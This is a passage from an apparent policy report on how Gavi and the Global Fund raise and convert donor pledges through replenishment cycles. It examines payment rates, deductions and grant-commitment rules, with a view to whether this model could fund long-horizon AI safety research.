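# Replenishment funding at Gavi and the Global Fund, and whether it could pay for long-horizon AI safety research

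## How Gavi and the Global Fund raise their money

Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria are two of the largest international health funds, both based in Geneva. Gavi, which began work in 2000, pays for vaccines in lower-income countries and helps those countries deliver them. The Global Fund, created in 2002, pays for the prevention, testing and treatment of the three diseases in its name. It raises more than US$5 billion a year and invests it in over 100 countries, according to its *Annual Financial Report 2025*.

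Gavi and the Global Fund earn little income of their own. Governments provide most of their money, and foundations and companies provide the rest. Every few years, each fund raises money through a process called replenishment. It asks donors for a new sum, donors make pledges, and the fund plans its next period around the total pledged.

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems safe, and this report calls it long-horizon if its funders expect results only after more than one three-to-five-year funding cycle. A ten-year programme funded the same way would have to get through at least two rounds of pledging on Gavi's schedule and more than three on the Global Fund's. Whether this could work depends on how much of the pledged money donors pay, how sharply totals change between rounds, and whether longer pledges or compulsory dues are any more reliable.

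### Who runs the funds, and why donors owe them nothing

The Global Fund's Board sets strategy and approves the money for grants. It includes donor governments, governments that receive grants, civil society groups, companies, private foundations and people living with the diseases. A Secretariat in Geneva does the daily work. It has no offices in the countries it supports, where independent organisations run the programmes. Gavi's Board has a similar mix, including seats for the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN children's agency UNICEF, the World Bank, the Gates Foundation, vaccine manufacturers and several independent individuals. Gavi lists Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, as the chair.

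A voluntary contribution is money that a donor chooses to give, in an amount the donor decides. An assessed contribution is a payment that a member state owes an organisation under the organisation's founding treaty or rules, and an agreed scale sets the amount. WHO charges its members assessed contributions. Gavi and the Global Fund cannot, because they are foundations under Swiss law and have no member states. No government has ratified a treaty promising to fund them. Switzerland granted the Global Fund the status of an international organisation in 2004, and the United States designated it a public international organisation in 2006, but this recognition gives it privileges and immunities without obliging anyone to contribute.

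Donors can lose influence if they don't pay. In *Beyond the headline*, an analysis for the Donor Tracker, Welch and Laub (2026) report that the United States lost its seat on Gavi's Board after the Trump administration disbursed nothing. Giving can also bring influence, as it has for South Korea, whose contributions to the Global Fund now qualify it to join a voting constituency on the Fund's Board.

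Gavi requires the countries it helps to pay part of the cost of their vaccines, and the share rises as their economies grow. These countries paid a record US$301 million in 2025, according to a Gavi release carried by allAfrica (2026). All of them met their obligations for the year, except those with waivers or other flexibility because of humanitarian emergencies, according to *Lower-income countries investing record US$ 302 million in immunisation programmes in 2025* (2026) from the Emirati news agency WAM.

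### From investment case to spending decision

A replenishment starts with an investment case, a document setting out what the fund could achieve with a given sum. That sum is the target, and no donor is obliged to contribute to it. In June 2024, Gavi's Board approved a target of US$11.9 billion for 2026 to 2030. The Global Fund launched its latest investment case in February 2025 and asked for US$18 billion.

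The campaign for pledges comes next. The Global Fund's *Update on Resource Mobilization and the Eighth Replenishment* (2026) describes how staff and Board leaders spent 2025 visiting donor capitals to win over ministers and the officials who control budgets. They also contacted members of parliament in nearly 50 countries and sought support at the year's G7 and G20 meetings, while allied advocacy groups ran public campaigns and wrote letters. Some donors pledge well before the campaign ends. When Gavi launched its investment case, the United States, France, Spain and private donors together promised at least US$2.4 billion, according to DevelopmentAid's *Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance unveils plans for next 5-year period*.

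The campaign leads up to a pledging summit hosted by one or more governments. President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa and the British Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, co-hosted the summit for the Global Fund's Eighth Replenishment in Johannesburg on 21 November 2025. Five heads of state or government took part, and donors announced their pledges live or by video. Much of a summit's value presumably comes from its deadline and its audience, which make a government with nothing to announce conspicuous.

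A pledge is only a public statement until the donor and the fund negotiate a contribution agreement, which sets an amount and a payment schedule. The cash arrives later, and is sometimes less than the donor announced.

Finally, the Board decides how much to spend. In February 2026, with US$12.64 billion in pledges, the Global Fund's Board approved US$10.78 billion for allocations, the amounts that countries may plan to spend in the coming grant cycle. It also approved US$260 million for "catalytic investments", such as wider access to new health products. The Global Fund presented the second sum as a complement to the first. But according to *Global Fund Board's 54th Meeting*, an article by Djoko Kamgain for the watchdog Aidspan, the US$260 million came out of the US$10.78 billion, leaving US$10.52 billion. The Board then added US$263 million, which brought the sum for countries back to US$10.783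 billion.

The pledges exceed the money for allocation by about US$1.86 billion. The Board has approved US$930 million for the Global Fund's operating costs over the grant cycle, according to the Global Fund (2026), which would explain about half of the difference. Deductions for money that the fund does not expect to receive, or cannot use freely, probably explain much of the rest.

Gavi's Board made its decision sooner. In July 2025, a month after its summit, it settled on a US$10 billion spending plan but kept its fundraising target at US$11.9 billion.

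### Where the model comes from

Replenishment is older than either fund. In 1960 the World Bank's members set up the International Development Association (IDA) to lend to the poorest countries on very easy terms. These loans do not bring in enough to fund new ones, so richer members have to contribute more money. Their representatives now meet every three years to agree on how much.

The Global Fund had no such system at first. From 2002 it accepted pledges whenever donors made them, often for only a year or two ahead. Its grants ran longer, and many paid for HIV drugs that patients would need for the rest of their lives. The Board therefore had to approve new grants without knowing how much money would be available to continue them. In the mid-2000s the Fund adopted periodic replenishments like IDA's, but made them voluntary, and the first round ended in London in September 2005. In its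 latest financial report, the Fund still credits the three-year cycle with providing predictability and allowing long-term planning. Gavi held its first full pledging conference in 2011.

### Three years and five

The Global Fund raises money for three years at a time and Gavi for five. A pledge to Gavi for the full period therefore lasts longer than many governments stay in office. Gavi's *Resource Mobilisation Update* (2026) notes that some donors have so far committed for shorter terms.

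The Global Fund's pledging and grant periods do not coincide. The Eighth Replenishment covers pledges for 2026 to 2028, but it pays for Grant Cycle 8, in which countries run their programmes from 2027 to 2029. In 2026 countries were still in the last year of Grant Cycle 7, which the Seventh Replenishment paid for. The Global Fund's own publications mix the two sets of dates. One version of its press release on the Board's February decision refers to a "2026-2028 implementation period", while the copy at allAfrica gives 2027 to 2029, which is correct for grants.

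Donors do not always fit their pledges to these periods either. Antena 3's *Sănătatea globală, abandonată pe rând de marii donatori*, a Romanian report that draws on Euronews, describes a Dutch increase from €180 million to €195.2 million. But the new pledge covers four years and the old one covered three, so the yearly amount fell from €60 million to about €49 million. The Global Fund's own account of the round lists the Dutch pledge as €146 million, about three quarters of €195.2 million, so the Secretariat seems to have counted only the three years that belong to the round.

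### Twelve rounds of pledging

The table lists every replenishment of both funds. For rounds up to 2020, it gives the rounded total each fund announced at its pledging event. The last two Global Fund totals include pledges made after the event.

| Fund | Pledging event | Period of pledges | Target (US$ billion) | Announced total (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund, First | London, September 2005 | 2006–2007 | about 7 | 3.7 |
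| Global Fund, Second | Berlin, September 2007 | 2008–2010 | no single figure | 9.7 |
| Global Fund, Third | New York, October 2010 | 2011–2013 | 13, 17 or 20 (three scenarios) | 11.7 |
| Global Fund, Fourth | Washington, December 2013 | 2014–2016 | 15 | 12.0 |
| Global Fund, Fifth | Montreal, September 2016 | 2017–2019 | 13 | 12.9 |
| Global Fund, Sixth | Lyon, October 2019 | 2020–2022 | 14 | 14.0 |
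| Global Fund, Seventh | New York, September 2022 | 2023–2025 | 18 | 15.85 |
| Global Fund, Eighth | Johannesburg, November 2025 | 2026–2028 | 18 | 12.64 |
| Gavi, first | London, June 2011 | 2011–2015 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Gavi, second | Berlin, January 2015 | 2016–2020 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Gavi, third | London (online), June 2020 | 2021–2025 | 7.4 | 8.8 |
| Gavi, fourth | Brussels, June 2025 | 2026–2030 | 11.9 | over 9 |

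Gavi met or beat its target three times in a row before falling short in 2025. The Global Fund has reached its target once, in 2019, and came very close in 2016. These results are a limited measure of fundraising success because each fund sets its own target. In 2016 the Global Fund asked for US$2 billion less than it had three years earlier, which made it much easier to come close.

The two funds' latest totals also measure different things. At its Brussels summit, Gavi (2025) announced more than US$9 billion against a budget of US$11.9 billion. Its July 2026 breakdown shows that this total includes about US$1.6 billion in existing resources, such as investment income and funds carried over from the previous period. Another US$7.4 billion comes from direct contributions and from commitments to a facility that borrows against donors' future payments, but this includes US$1.6 billion that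 donors have agreed to redirect from a pandemic vaccine pool. Without the redirected money, about US$5.8 billion remains, close to the US$6 billion that Welch and Laub count as new pledges. They find that the United Kingdom, Germany and Norway alone included US$800 million of earlier commitments in their headline figures.

Neither headline total has moved much since. The Global Fund counted US$11.34 billion at the Johannesburg summit, US$11.9 billion in late January 2026 and what it called a final outcome of US$12.64 billion at the February Board meeting. The European Commission announced €700 million after that meeting, but the total in Euronews' report on the pledge still works out at 70% of the target. After the Board met again in October, UA.News' *Dr. Mark Dybul to lead the Global Fund from 2027* still gave US$12.64 billion against the US$18 billion target, and the Global Fund's *Eighth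 Replenishment* web page gave the same total in November. At the October meeting, the Board approved a Malaria Impact Accelerator, which the Global Fund (2026) describes as a mechanism to raise additional money restricted to malaria.

Gavi still gives its total as "over US$9 billion", and in October 2026 it confirmed that it had not yet met its target. Japan pledged US$550 million after the Brussels summit, which Welch and Laub say the original US$9 billion did not include. The United States was among the early donors when Gavi launched its investment case, but at the summit the Trump administration announced that it intended to cut its funding, as Devex's *Gavi pledges fall short about $2.9B as US pulls out* reported. Gavi has welcomed the US government's statement that it intends to release US$600 million that Congress had appropriated for 2025 and 2026. Roughly US$1 billion of Gavi's US$10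 billion spending plan still depends on unconfirmed pledges and on other money that it hopes to find.

### The rolling campaign of 2025

The Global Fund had previously built each replenishment campaign around a single pledging event. For its Eighth Replenishment, in 2025, it ran what it called a rolling replenishment, which launched in February, took pledges at international meetings in Seville in July, New York in September and Berlin in October, and ended with the Johannesburg summit. According to the financial report, it made the change because elections and changes of government had made it hard to predict when any donor would be able to commit, and the Secretariat wanted to secure each pledge as soon as it was available.

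The drawback is that a campaign with many dates has no real deadline. The Secretariat reports that it struggled to maintain urgency and visibility over so many months, and that it had to keep early commitments from taking the pressure off donors who had yet to pledge. That worry seems reasonable, since a finance ministry that would rather wait can point to the next pledging date or, after the summit, say that the fund is still collecting.

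Some donors could not have met a single deadline. France, Japan and the European Commission came to the Global Fund's Johannesburg summit without a figure because they had not finished their internal procedures. Japan announced ¥81 billion four days later, and the Global Fund raised US$1.3 billion, about a tenth of its final total, after the summit. Gavi did not describe its campaign as rolling, but it had the same problem in Brussels, where several existing donors could not pledge because of their budget calendars.

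It is impossible to tell from one round whether the rolling format raised or lowered that total, and 2025 was an unusually bad year to try it. Official development assistance fell by 23.1% in real terms, the largest single-year drop on record, according to OECD data that Welch and Laub cite. The Seventh Replenishment, which had a conventional summit in a better year, also missed its target of US$18 billion.

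## How much of what donors announce is paid

The Global Fund asked donors for US$18 billion for its Seventh Replenishment, which covered 2023 to 2025. Donors announced US$15.85 billion, and the Fund expected to receive about US$13.9 billion of that in a form it could use. By the end of 2025, donors had signed agreements for US$12.22 billion and paid US$11.89 billion, which left a quarter of the announced amount unpaid.

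### From target to cash

The target is only a request. An announced pledge matters politically, but the Global Fund does not enter it in its accounts.

The adjusted pledge is the Fund's estimate of how much it will receive and be able to use. The Fund subtracts from the announced pledge any money it does not expect to receive, or that the donor has kept for other uses. It then plans its grants from the result.

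A signed contribution agreement is the first of the five amounts to appear in the accounts. The Fund usually books the whole agreement as income on the day of signature, even if the donor will pay in instalments over several years. If an agreement has substantial conditions, the Fund books the income only as it meets those conditions. It held US$199 million of these conditional agreements at the end of 2025. Cash, the last amount, is the money donors have transferred.

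| Amount | Seventh Replenishment at 31 December 2025 (US$ billion) | Share of announced pledges | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 18 | 114% | What the Fund wanted |
| Announced pledges | 15.85 | 100% | What donors said in public |
| Adjusted pledges | about 13.9 | 88% | What the Fund thought it could plan with |
| Signed agreements | 12.22 | 77% | What donors had put in writing |
| Cash received | 11.89 | 75% | What the Fund had in hand or had already spent |

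The Global Fund's pledge conversion rate was 86% of adjusted pledges, below its target of 90%, according to its *2023-2028 Strategic Performance Report* (2026). Adjusted pledges exclude money the Fund does not expect to receive, so this rate tests the Fund's forecasting. Against announced pledges, the rate was 75%. That figure is the better guide to how much of a pledging summit's total the Fund will be able to spend.

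Several of these percentages are nearly the same but measure different things. Announced pledges came to 88% of the target. The Fund had also signed agreements with 88% of its donors by number (73 of 83). It reports a "pledge quality" of 86% for the round, which appears to be adjusted pledges as a share of announced ones and is separate from the 86% that donors had paid.

The adjusted total also seems to have changed over time. When the Fund planned its grants in late 2022, it had US$15.67 billion in announced pledges, 86% of which is about US$13.5 billion. By 2026 it was using US$13.9 billion. New pledges of US$185 million account for less than half of the increase, and exchange-rate changes may account for the rest. A pledge conversion rate can therefore rise or fall without any donor paying more or less.

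Donors had paid US$3.96 billion less than they announced, and nearly all of this gap arose before they signed agreements. The Fund removed about US$1.95 billion when it adjusted the pledges. It still expected another US$1.7 billion or so that no donor had signed for. Only about US$330 million was signed for but unpaid, and donors had paid the other 97% of what they had signed for.

### What the Global Fund deducts from a pledge

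The largest deduction from the announced total of the Seventh Replenishment probably came from a condition on the largest pledge. The United States offered US$1 for every US$2 that other donors gave, up to US$6 billion. The Fund counted the full US$6 billion in its total, but other donors pledged only about US$9.85 billion of the US$12 billion needed, which was enough to unlock US$4.93 billion. The total therefore included US$1.07 billion that the United States did not have to pay, even if every other donor paid its pledge in full.

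A condition like this gives other governments a reason to pledge more, and the Fund used it that way. The Global Fund's *Update on Resource Mobilization* (2023) explains that the Fund kept seeking new money after the summit partly to draw more of the American offer. The US$185 million it found by the end of 2025 would have drawn about US$93 million more from the United States.

The matching condition does not explain the whole American shortfall. By the end of 2025 the United States had paid US$3.12 billion, 52% of its announced pledge. Other donors had paid about US$8.77 billion, so the United States could have paid about US$4.38 billion even under a strict rule that matched only cash already received.

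The next deduction is for technical assistance. Some donors keep part of their pledge, which the Fund calls a set-aside, and spend it on experts and other support for the countries that run the grants. This money never reaches the Fund's account and the Fund cannot allocate it to a country, though the donor can fairly describe it as a contribution to the fight against the three diseases. Set-asides in the Seventh Replenishment came to about US$700 million, close to 40% more than in the Sixth. The Secretariat was worried enough about the trend to plan talks with donors on limiting such restrictions.

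Exchange rates can also change how much the Fund receives, because most governments pledge in their own currency while the Fund plans and reports in US dollars. The Global Fund (2025) converted Germany's €1 billion to US$1,154 million in its list of pledges from the Johannesburg summit. If the euro then fell by 10% against the dollar, Germany could pay its pledge in full and the Fund would still receive about US$115 million less than the listed amount.

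To limit this risk, the Fund's treasury hedges pledges soon after donors announce them, using contracts that fix the exchange rate. The hedges have worked fairly well. In 2025, currency movements alone would have gained the Fund US$46 million, but the hedges lost US$104 million, leaving a net loss of US$59 million after rounding. In 2024, the hedges turned a currency loss of US$75 million into a gain of US$10 million. These amounts are small compared with the more than US$4 billion the Fund received in each of those years.

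Finally, the Fund makes an allowance for the risk that a donor will pay less than it promised, or nothing.

In the Seventh Replenishment, the unmatched American money and the set-asides together come to about US$1.77 billion, out of total deductions of about US$1.95 billion. That would leave less than US$200 million for exchange rates, default risk and everything else. The estimate is rough, because the Fund may have calculated the American deduction differently, and some of the set-asides may have come out of the American pledge. Still, it suggests that announced pledges exceeded adjusted ones mostly because the headline included money that was conditional or that donors had always meant to spend themselves, rather than because donors broke promises.

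Deductions for the Eighth Replenishment are much smaller. The Global Fund's *2026 – 2028 Allocation Period* (2026), the paper on which the Board based its spending decision, deducts US$588 million from announced pledges of US$12.643 billion, leaving US$12.055 billion, or 95%. If the Fund has judged the risks correctly, the Johannesburg total is a better guide to its income than the New York total was.

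The same paper accounts for the US$1.86 billion gap between those pledges and the US$10.78 billion that the Board approved for allocations. Besides the US$588 million, the Fund subtracted US$930 million for operating costs and US$544 million that donors had earmarked for particular purposes. It then added US$200 million that it expected to have left over from the previous period. Most of the earmarked money, US$428 million, came from private donors. Another US$117 million was for debt swaps, in which a creditor cancels a debt and the debtor spends money on health programmes instead. The adjusted total still includes earmarked money, so the Fund can't always choose which country receives the money from an adjusted pledge.

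### How fast the cash arrives

The table shows how much of each round's adjusted pledges donors had paid at various points. Gaps mean only that the table has no comparable figure.

| Point in the round | Fifth (2017–2019) | Sixth (2020–2022) | Seventh (2023–2025) | Eighth (2026–2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months after the start | – | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Six months after the start | – | – | 9% | – |
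| End of the first year | – | – | 28% | – |
| Middle of the second year | – | – | 40% | – |
| Three months before the end | – | – | 83% | – |
| End of the third year | – | – | 86% | – |
| Three months after the end | 95% | 92% | 86% | – |
| Six months after the end | – | 93% | – | – |
| Eighteen months after the end | – | over 99%, including COVID-19 pledges | – | – |

Donors pay much of their money late in the period, even when nothing has gone wrong. Halfway through the Seventh Replenishment, in June 2024, they had paid US$5.4 billion, or 40% of adjusted pledges. The Global Fund's *Update on Resource Mobilization and the Eighth Replenishment Action Plan* (2024) describes this as comparable with the Sixth Replenishment at the same point. Donors paid another US$6.5 billion over the next eighteen months.

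The timing of a single payment can also distort the rate for a particular date. The Global Fund reported 28% at the end of 2023, two percentage points below its target for that date. Aidspan explained that one large payment, which would have carried the Fund past the target, came a month late, in January. A reader who saw only the December figure might have wrongly suspected a problem with donors.

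The Sixth Replenishment is the best evidence that donors used to pay nearly everything in the end. Donors had paid 92% of their adjusted pledges three months after the period closed, and over 99% by June 2024. The later figure includes pledges for the Fund's COVID-19 programme, so the two are not strictly comparable. But with over 99% paid, the unpaid balance could not have been much more than US$180 million. Even if all of that was owed on the ordinary pledges for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, donors would have paid at least 98% of those pledges.

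The Seventh Replenishment has not followed the same course. Donors had paid 86% of their adjusted pledges by the end of December 2025, and the share was the same at the end of March 2026. By then the Global Fund reported US$11.9 billion in cash received, with about US$2 billion still unpaid. The value of signed agreements rose by only about US$20 million over those three months. The Fund called the failure of several donors to pay in full "a concern" and was still trying to find out why.

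Most of the shortfall comes from the United States. The other donors had paid about 89% of what they announced, before any deduction for set-asides. If the United States owed US$4.93 billion under the matching rule, it was about US$1.8 billion short, which would be most of the US$2 billion still missing. The Fund had also begun to worry in early 2025 that some pledges would not be paid, and it cut grants that were already running because it could not wait until 2026 to find out.

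By the end of March 2026, donors had paid US$921 million towards the Global Fund's Eighth Replenishment, or 8% of what they had pledged, and 37% of donors had signed agreements, worth US$2.8 billion. The share paid is slightly higher than in earlier rounds at the same stage, which the Fund finds encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how much donors will eventually pay. The Seventh Replenishment was also ahead of the Sixth at this stage, with 7% paid against 5%, and finished well behind it.

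### What is in Gavi's "over US$9 billion"

Only about US$5.8 billion of Gavi's headline total for 2026 to 2030 is new money. The breakdown below comes from Gavi's paper for its July 2026 Board meeting, except for the figure for other direct contributions, which is Gavi's US$7.4 billion subtotal minus the other amounts.

| Part of the total | US$ million | New money from donors? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier pledges to Gavi's borrowing facility, and a reserve that Gavi has released | 776 | No |
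| Funds carried over from 2021–2025 | 242 | No |
| Investment and interest income | 684 | No |
| Pandemic vaccine money that donors have agreed to redirect | about 1,600 | No |
| New commitments to the borrowing facility, which sells bonds | 566 | Yes |
| Other new direct contributions | about 5,200 | Yes |
| Total | about 9,100 | About 5,800 is new |

Gavi gives the subtotal for the first three items as US$1.6 billion, but they add up to US$1.7 billion, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. It makes little difference to the total, which is over US$9 billion with the larger figure and almost exactly US$9 billion with the smaller one.

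Gavi is right to count the older money when working out what it can afford, because its US$11.9 billion target was a budget for five years of vaccination, and a dollar of interest buys as much vaccine as a dollar from a donor. The redirected pandemic money may even be among the safest parts of the total, because donors have already provided it and need only agree to a new use. But only the new money, which comes to slightly under half of the target, shows how much donors were willing to give in 2025.

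Redirected money also makes the signed agreements harder to interpret. By July 2026, Gavi had signed 29 agreements worth US$2.7 billion, which it describes as about 35% of the total by value. That implies a total of about US$7.7 billion, which matches the US$7.4 billion of new and redirected contributions plus US$323 million in pledges that donors had not yet confirmed. The signed agreements cover 30% of the US$9 billion headline figure.

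But the US$2.7 billion includes amendments that only change the purpose of pandemic money. If donors had signed amendments for all US$1.6 billion of the pandemic money, only US$1.1 billion of the signed total would be new. The amount of new money is therefore between US$1.1 billion and US$2.7 billion. Gavi does not say in the paper how much cash it has received for the new period, so its conversion rate cannot be compared with the Global Fund's.

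A low share of signed pledges is not alarming in itself six months into a five-year period. Gavi's unconfirmed pledges fell from US$887 million in December 2025 to US$323 million the following July, although some donors confirmed theirs by redirecting pandemic money instead of offering more.

Gavi's US$10 billion spending plan also relies on US$655 million that is even less certain. Up to US$300 million could come from new or larger pledges, or from more redirected money. The other US$355 million would come from balances in the schemes Gavi used to buy COVID-19 vaccines, if donors approve and the money becomes available.

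The total excludes some donor money. Donors have committed US$1.2 billion to a programme that supports vaccine manufacturing in Africa and US$500 million to a fund for responding quickly to outbreaks. Gavi has identified US$189 million of the manufacturing money that it might use for needs that have emerged since it set the US$10 billion plan. The Board would have to approve the change.

### Delayed, withdrawn and partial pledges

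The American matching offer shows that a pledge can be the most a donor will give. Other donors have used or avoided the word "pledge" in ways that make totals just as hard to compare.

The European Commission did not announce an amount for the Global Fund in Johannesburg in November 2025. According to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge*, it claimed that it could not legally make a multi-year pledge because the replenishment spans two of the EU's long-term budgets. The current budget ends in 2027, while the Eighth Replenishment runs until the end of 2028.

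The Commission pledged €700 million after the Fund's February Board meeting, only 2% less than the €715 million it pledged for the previous round. By the end of 2025, it had paid €705 million of that earlier pledge, or 99%. The delay was therefore a poor guide to both how much the Commission would pledge and how reliably it pays. A donor that waits for authority to spend money before announcing it may look worse at a summit than one that announces early and pays half.

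The Fund's total barely changed when the Commission pledged roughly US$800 million, going from US$12.643 billion in February to US$12.65 billion at the end of March. The Fund had probably already counted the money. Its July 2026 update lists the Commission among several donors whose pledges were either new or had previously appeared under "Other Public Donors". A system the Fund introduced for this round to handle uncertain pledges lets it use that heading for money that a donor has indicated but not formally announced. Part of the February total of "announced" pledges therefore seems to have been money that nobody had yet announced, though the Commission did later pledge it.

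In June 2024, under the Biden administration, the United States pledged US$1.58 billion to Gavi for 2026 to 2030, or 13% of Gavi's target. The Trump administration withdrew the pledge, announcing cuts a year after it was made and before the new period had begun.

Congress has not agreed to a complete withdrawal. It appropriated US$600 million for Gavi for 2025 and 2026, or US$300 million a year, which is close to the original US pledge that averaged US$316 million a year. But the administration paid nothing, and the United States lost its seat on Gavi's Board as a result. The government has since said that it intends to release the money.

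If the donor pays out the appropriation, Gavi will receive 38% of the original pledge. Part of the appropriation was for 2025, which belongs to Gavi's previous period, so less than 38% may count towards the new one. A payment for two years also would not restore the pledge for the other years.

The case shows that an American payment requires at least three decisions. An administration pledges the money, Congress appropriates it each year, and an administration, possibly a different one, releases it. An appropriation is much stronger evidence than a pledge that money will arrive, but in this case even appropriated money was not paid on time.

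**Donors that pledge for less than the full period** can cause the opposite problem, making a total look too low. Sweden pledged SEK 3 billion to the Global Fund for 2023 to 2025, and has so far pledged SEK 683 million to the Eighth Replenishment, for 2026 only. The new pledge is 77% smaller in total but 32% smaller per year, down from SEK 1 billion to SEK 683 million. Kuwait has also pledged only for 2026, offering US$500,000 after a three-year pledge of US$9.5 million, a cut of more than 80% even per year.

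The Fund will have to ask both governments again for 2027 and 2028, though neither has refused to pay. Gavi has the same problem over a longer period, since some of its donors have not committed for all five years. It hopes to find US$300 million in extra pledges or redirected money, and it treats later pledges from these donors as one possible source. A one-year pledge is less useful to the recipient than one year of a three-year pledge of the same annual amount, because the recipient cannot safely sign a three-year contract with only one year of funding pledged.

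### Late payment, reduced payment and default

A donor that has not paid its pledge may be late and still intend to pay in full. It may have reduced its contribution, either openly or by letting the balance lapse. Or it may have defaulted, which here means not paying money it signed an agreement to give. Outsiders may not be able to tell these cases apart for a year or more, because a donor that has decided not to pay rarely says so.

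Donors often pay late, usually without causing harm. The Global Fund received US$4.6 billion in cash during 2023, but only US$3.8 billion of it was for the Seventh Replenishment. Most of the other US$0.8 billion was presumably late money from the Sixth, whose period had ended in 2022. When an organisation runs one replenishment after another, late payments from the previous round help to cover delays in the current one. A new organisation in its first round would have no earlier payments still coming in.

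Donors to the Global Fund rarely used to pay less than they pledged. Based on the figures for the Sixth Replenishment, they left at most about 2% of adjusted pledges unpaid. For the Seventh, up to 14% could go unpaid if no more money comes in. The final share will depend mainly on how much the United States pays.

The Fund's table of pledges and payments shows that, at the end of 2025, 26 of the 51 public donors to the Seventh Replenishment had paid their announced pledge in full, including Germany, Canada, Norway, the Netherlands and Spain. Another 17 had paid part, and three of these, the European Commission, Tanzania and Paraguay, were short by 2% or less. The other eight had paid nothing.

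| Donor | Pledged to the Seventh Replenishment | Paid by 31 December 2025 | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | US$6,000 million | US$3,122 million | 52% |
| Australia | A$266 million | A$177 million | 67% |
| France | €1,596 million | €1,173 million | 74% |
| Sweden | SEK 3,000 million | SEK 2,383 million | 79% |
| Japan | US$1,080 million | US$941 million | 87% |
| United Kingdom | £1,000 million | £950 million | 95% |
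| Germany | €1,200 million | €1,200 million | 100% |
| Canada | C$1,210 million | C$1,210 million | 100% |

A low percentage does not necessarily mean that a donor broke its promise. The percentages are calculated from the announced amounts, so a donor that kept back money for technical assistance will appear to have underpaid even if it did what it said it would. Late payments may close some of the other gaps.

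The eight governments that had paid nothing were the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Guinea, Kenya, Malawi and Nigeria. Their pledges came to about US$35 million, or 0.2% of the announced total. Complete non-payment is therefore fairly common among governments but has almost no effect on the total raised. The large shortfalls come from rich donors that pay only part of a large pledge.

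Donors have defaulted on signed agreements even less often. At the end of 2025, they owed the Fund about US$2.07 billion under agreements that it had already booked as income, some of them for the new round. After reviewing each donor's credit and its political and economic situation, the Fund set aside US$60 million, about 3% of what donors owed, for possible non-payment. A year earlier, it had set aside US$26 million, about 1% of what they owed then.

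## How money is committed to grants before it arrives

The Seventh Replenishment pays for Global Fund grants that mostly run from 2024 to 2026. By the start of 2024, donors had paid 28% of their adjusted pledges for that round. If the Fund had waited for all the cash before committing to grants, it would still have been waiting in March 2026, when most of the grant period was over.

The Global Fund signs three-year grants against money it expects to receive, and follows a written policy on how much it can commit beyond the cash it holds. If it signed grants only for money already in its account, they would be small or short. A health ministry that starts patients on HIV treatment needs to know that it can buy their drugs next year too.

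### Which money counts

The Global Fund's *Amended and Restated Comprehensive Funding Policy* (2016) contains the rules. According to Macintyre, in *Board approves amended comprehensive funding policy to align with new funding model*, the Fund used to approve grants with only the prospect of money to pay for them, and so built up liabilities that could have harmed its programmes. An earlier version of the policy replaced that looser system with three tiers of safeguards, which the 2016 policy keeps.

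| Tier | Period | Money that counts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three years | Adjusted pledges, signed or not, and money left from earlier periods | Planned spending can't exceed the money expected |
| 2 | The next 12 months | Cash above the reserve, and signed promises payable within the year | The Fund can't take on payments that this money doesn't cover |
| 3 | Day to day | A cash reserve, then short-term borrowing | The reserve must cover three months of payments |

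A pledge without a signed agreement counts in the first tier but not the second. To count in the second, a promise must be written, unconditional and for a fixed amount in a convertible currency. The Fund must also be able to turn it into cash within a year without losing value. The Fund can borrow to cover a temporary gap, but not to award more grants or top up the reserve.

The Fund can sign three-year grants under these rules because it doesn't commit all the money when it signs. Each grant agreement depends on the recipient's performance and on funding being available. The Secretariat then commits the money in stages through annual funding decisions, and only these decisions create a debt in the accounts. At the end of 2024, the Fund owed US$3.8 billion under decisions it had already made. It had signed grants for another US$7.9 billion that it had not yet committed, according to the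 Global Fund's *2025 Interim Financial Report* (2025).

If the three-year forecast falls short by less than 5%, the policy requires the Secretariat to try to manage the gap without changing countries' allocations. If the gap is 5% or more, the Secretariat can ask the Board to authorise further measures. If nobody agrees on a solution in time, the policy requires every planned use of the money to be cut by the same proportion.

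### The calculation for 2026 to 2028

The Board applied the first tier when it decided on allocations in February 2026. The Global Fund set out the full calculation as follows.

| Step | US$ billion | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Announced pledges | 12.643 | 12.643 |
| Adjustments, such as set-asides, risk and exchange rates | −0.588 | 12.055 |
| Money left over from 2023–2025 | +0.200 | 12.255 |
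| Operating costs for 2027–2029 | −0.930 | 11.325 |
| Earmarked contributions | −0.544 | 10.781 |
| Total the Board approved for allocation | – | 10.780 |
| Centrally managed programmes ("catalytic investments") | −0.260 | 10.520 |
| Overallocation | +0.263 | 10.783 |

The rounded lines add up to US$10.781 billion, US$1 million more than the total the Board approved. The final figure is close to US$10.780 billion only because the last two lines nearly cancel out.

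The allowance for donors that fail to pay looks small. When a Board committee examined the adjustments in December 2025, they totalled US$632 million, and the Secretariat estimated that roughly US$550 million of this was for set-asides. That leaves about US$80 million, less than 1% of pledges, for default, exchange rates and everything else. In the previous round, 14% of adjusted pledges were still unpaid at the end of the period.

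The US$200 million left over was also a forecast. The Global Fund's *Financial Performance as at 30th September 2025* (2026) shows a projected surplus of US$113 million, plus US$397 million that the Fund expected to gain by the end of the cycle, much of it unspent cash in recipients' accounts. The Fund subtracted US$310 million from the total for its operating costs in 2026, a year that the US$930 million doesn't cover.

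The Fund overallocates, which means it offers countries slightly more than it expects to have, because some of them won't spend everything. It added 5% in the previous cycle and 2.5% in this one. The Secretariat chose the lower rate because it expected recipients to finish the current cycle with only 2.5% to 3.5% of their money unspent, down from 5% to 8% in earlier cycles. If every country spent its full allocation this time, the Fund would be US$263 million short.

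### Pledges that nobody has announced

The Fund uses its Pledge Confidence Framework to decide which unannounced pledges it can count. The framework sorts pledges into three classes. An announced pledge is public and fully documented, for example in a signed pledge sheet or a national budget. A pledge intent is a donor's indication that a pledge is coming, with an amount or a range. An anticipated pledge is based only on the Fund's judgement of how negotiations are going, without a formal pledge or letter.

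Anticipated pledges have to pass what the Fund calls the 90-90-90 rule:

- The Secretariat must be 90% confident that the pledge will materialise, and must record why.
- At least 90% of the money must be free of earmarks.
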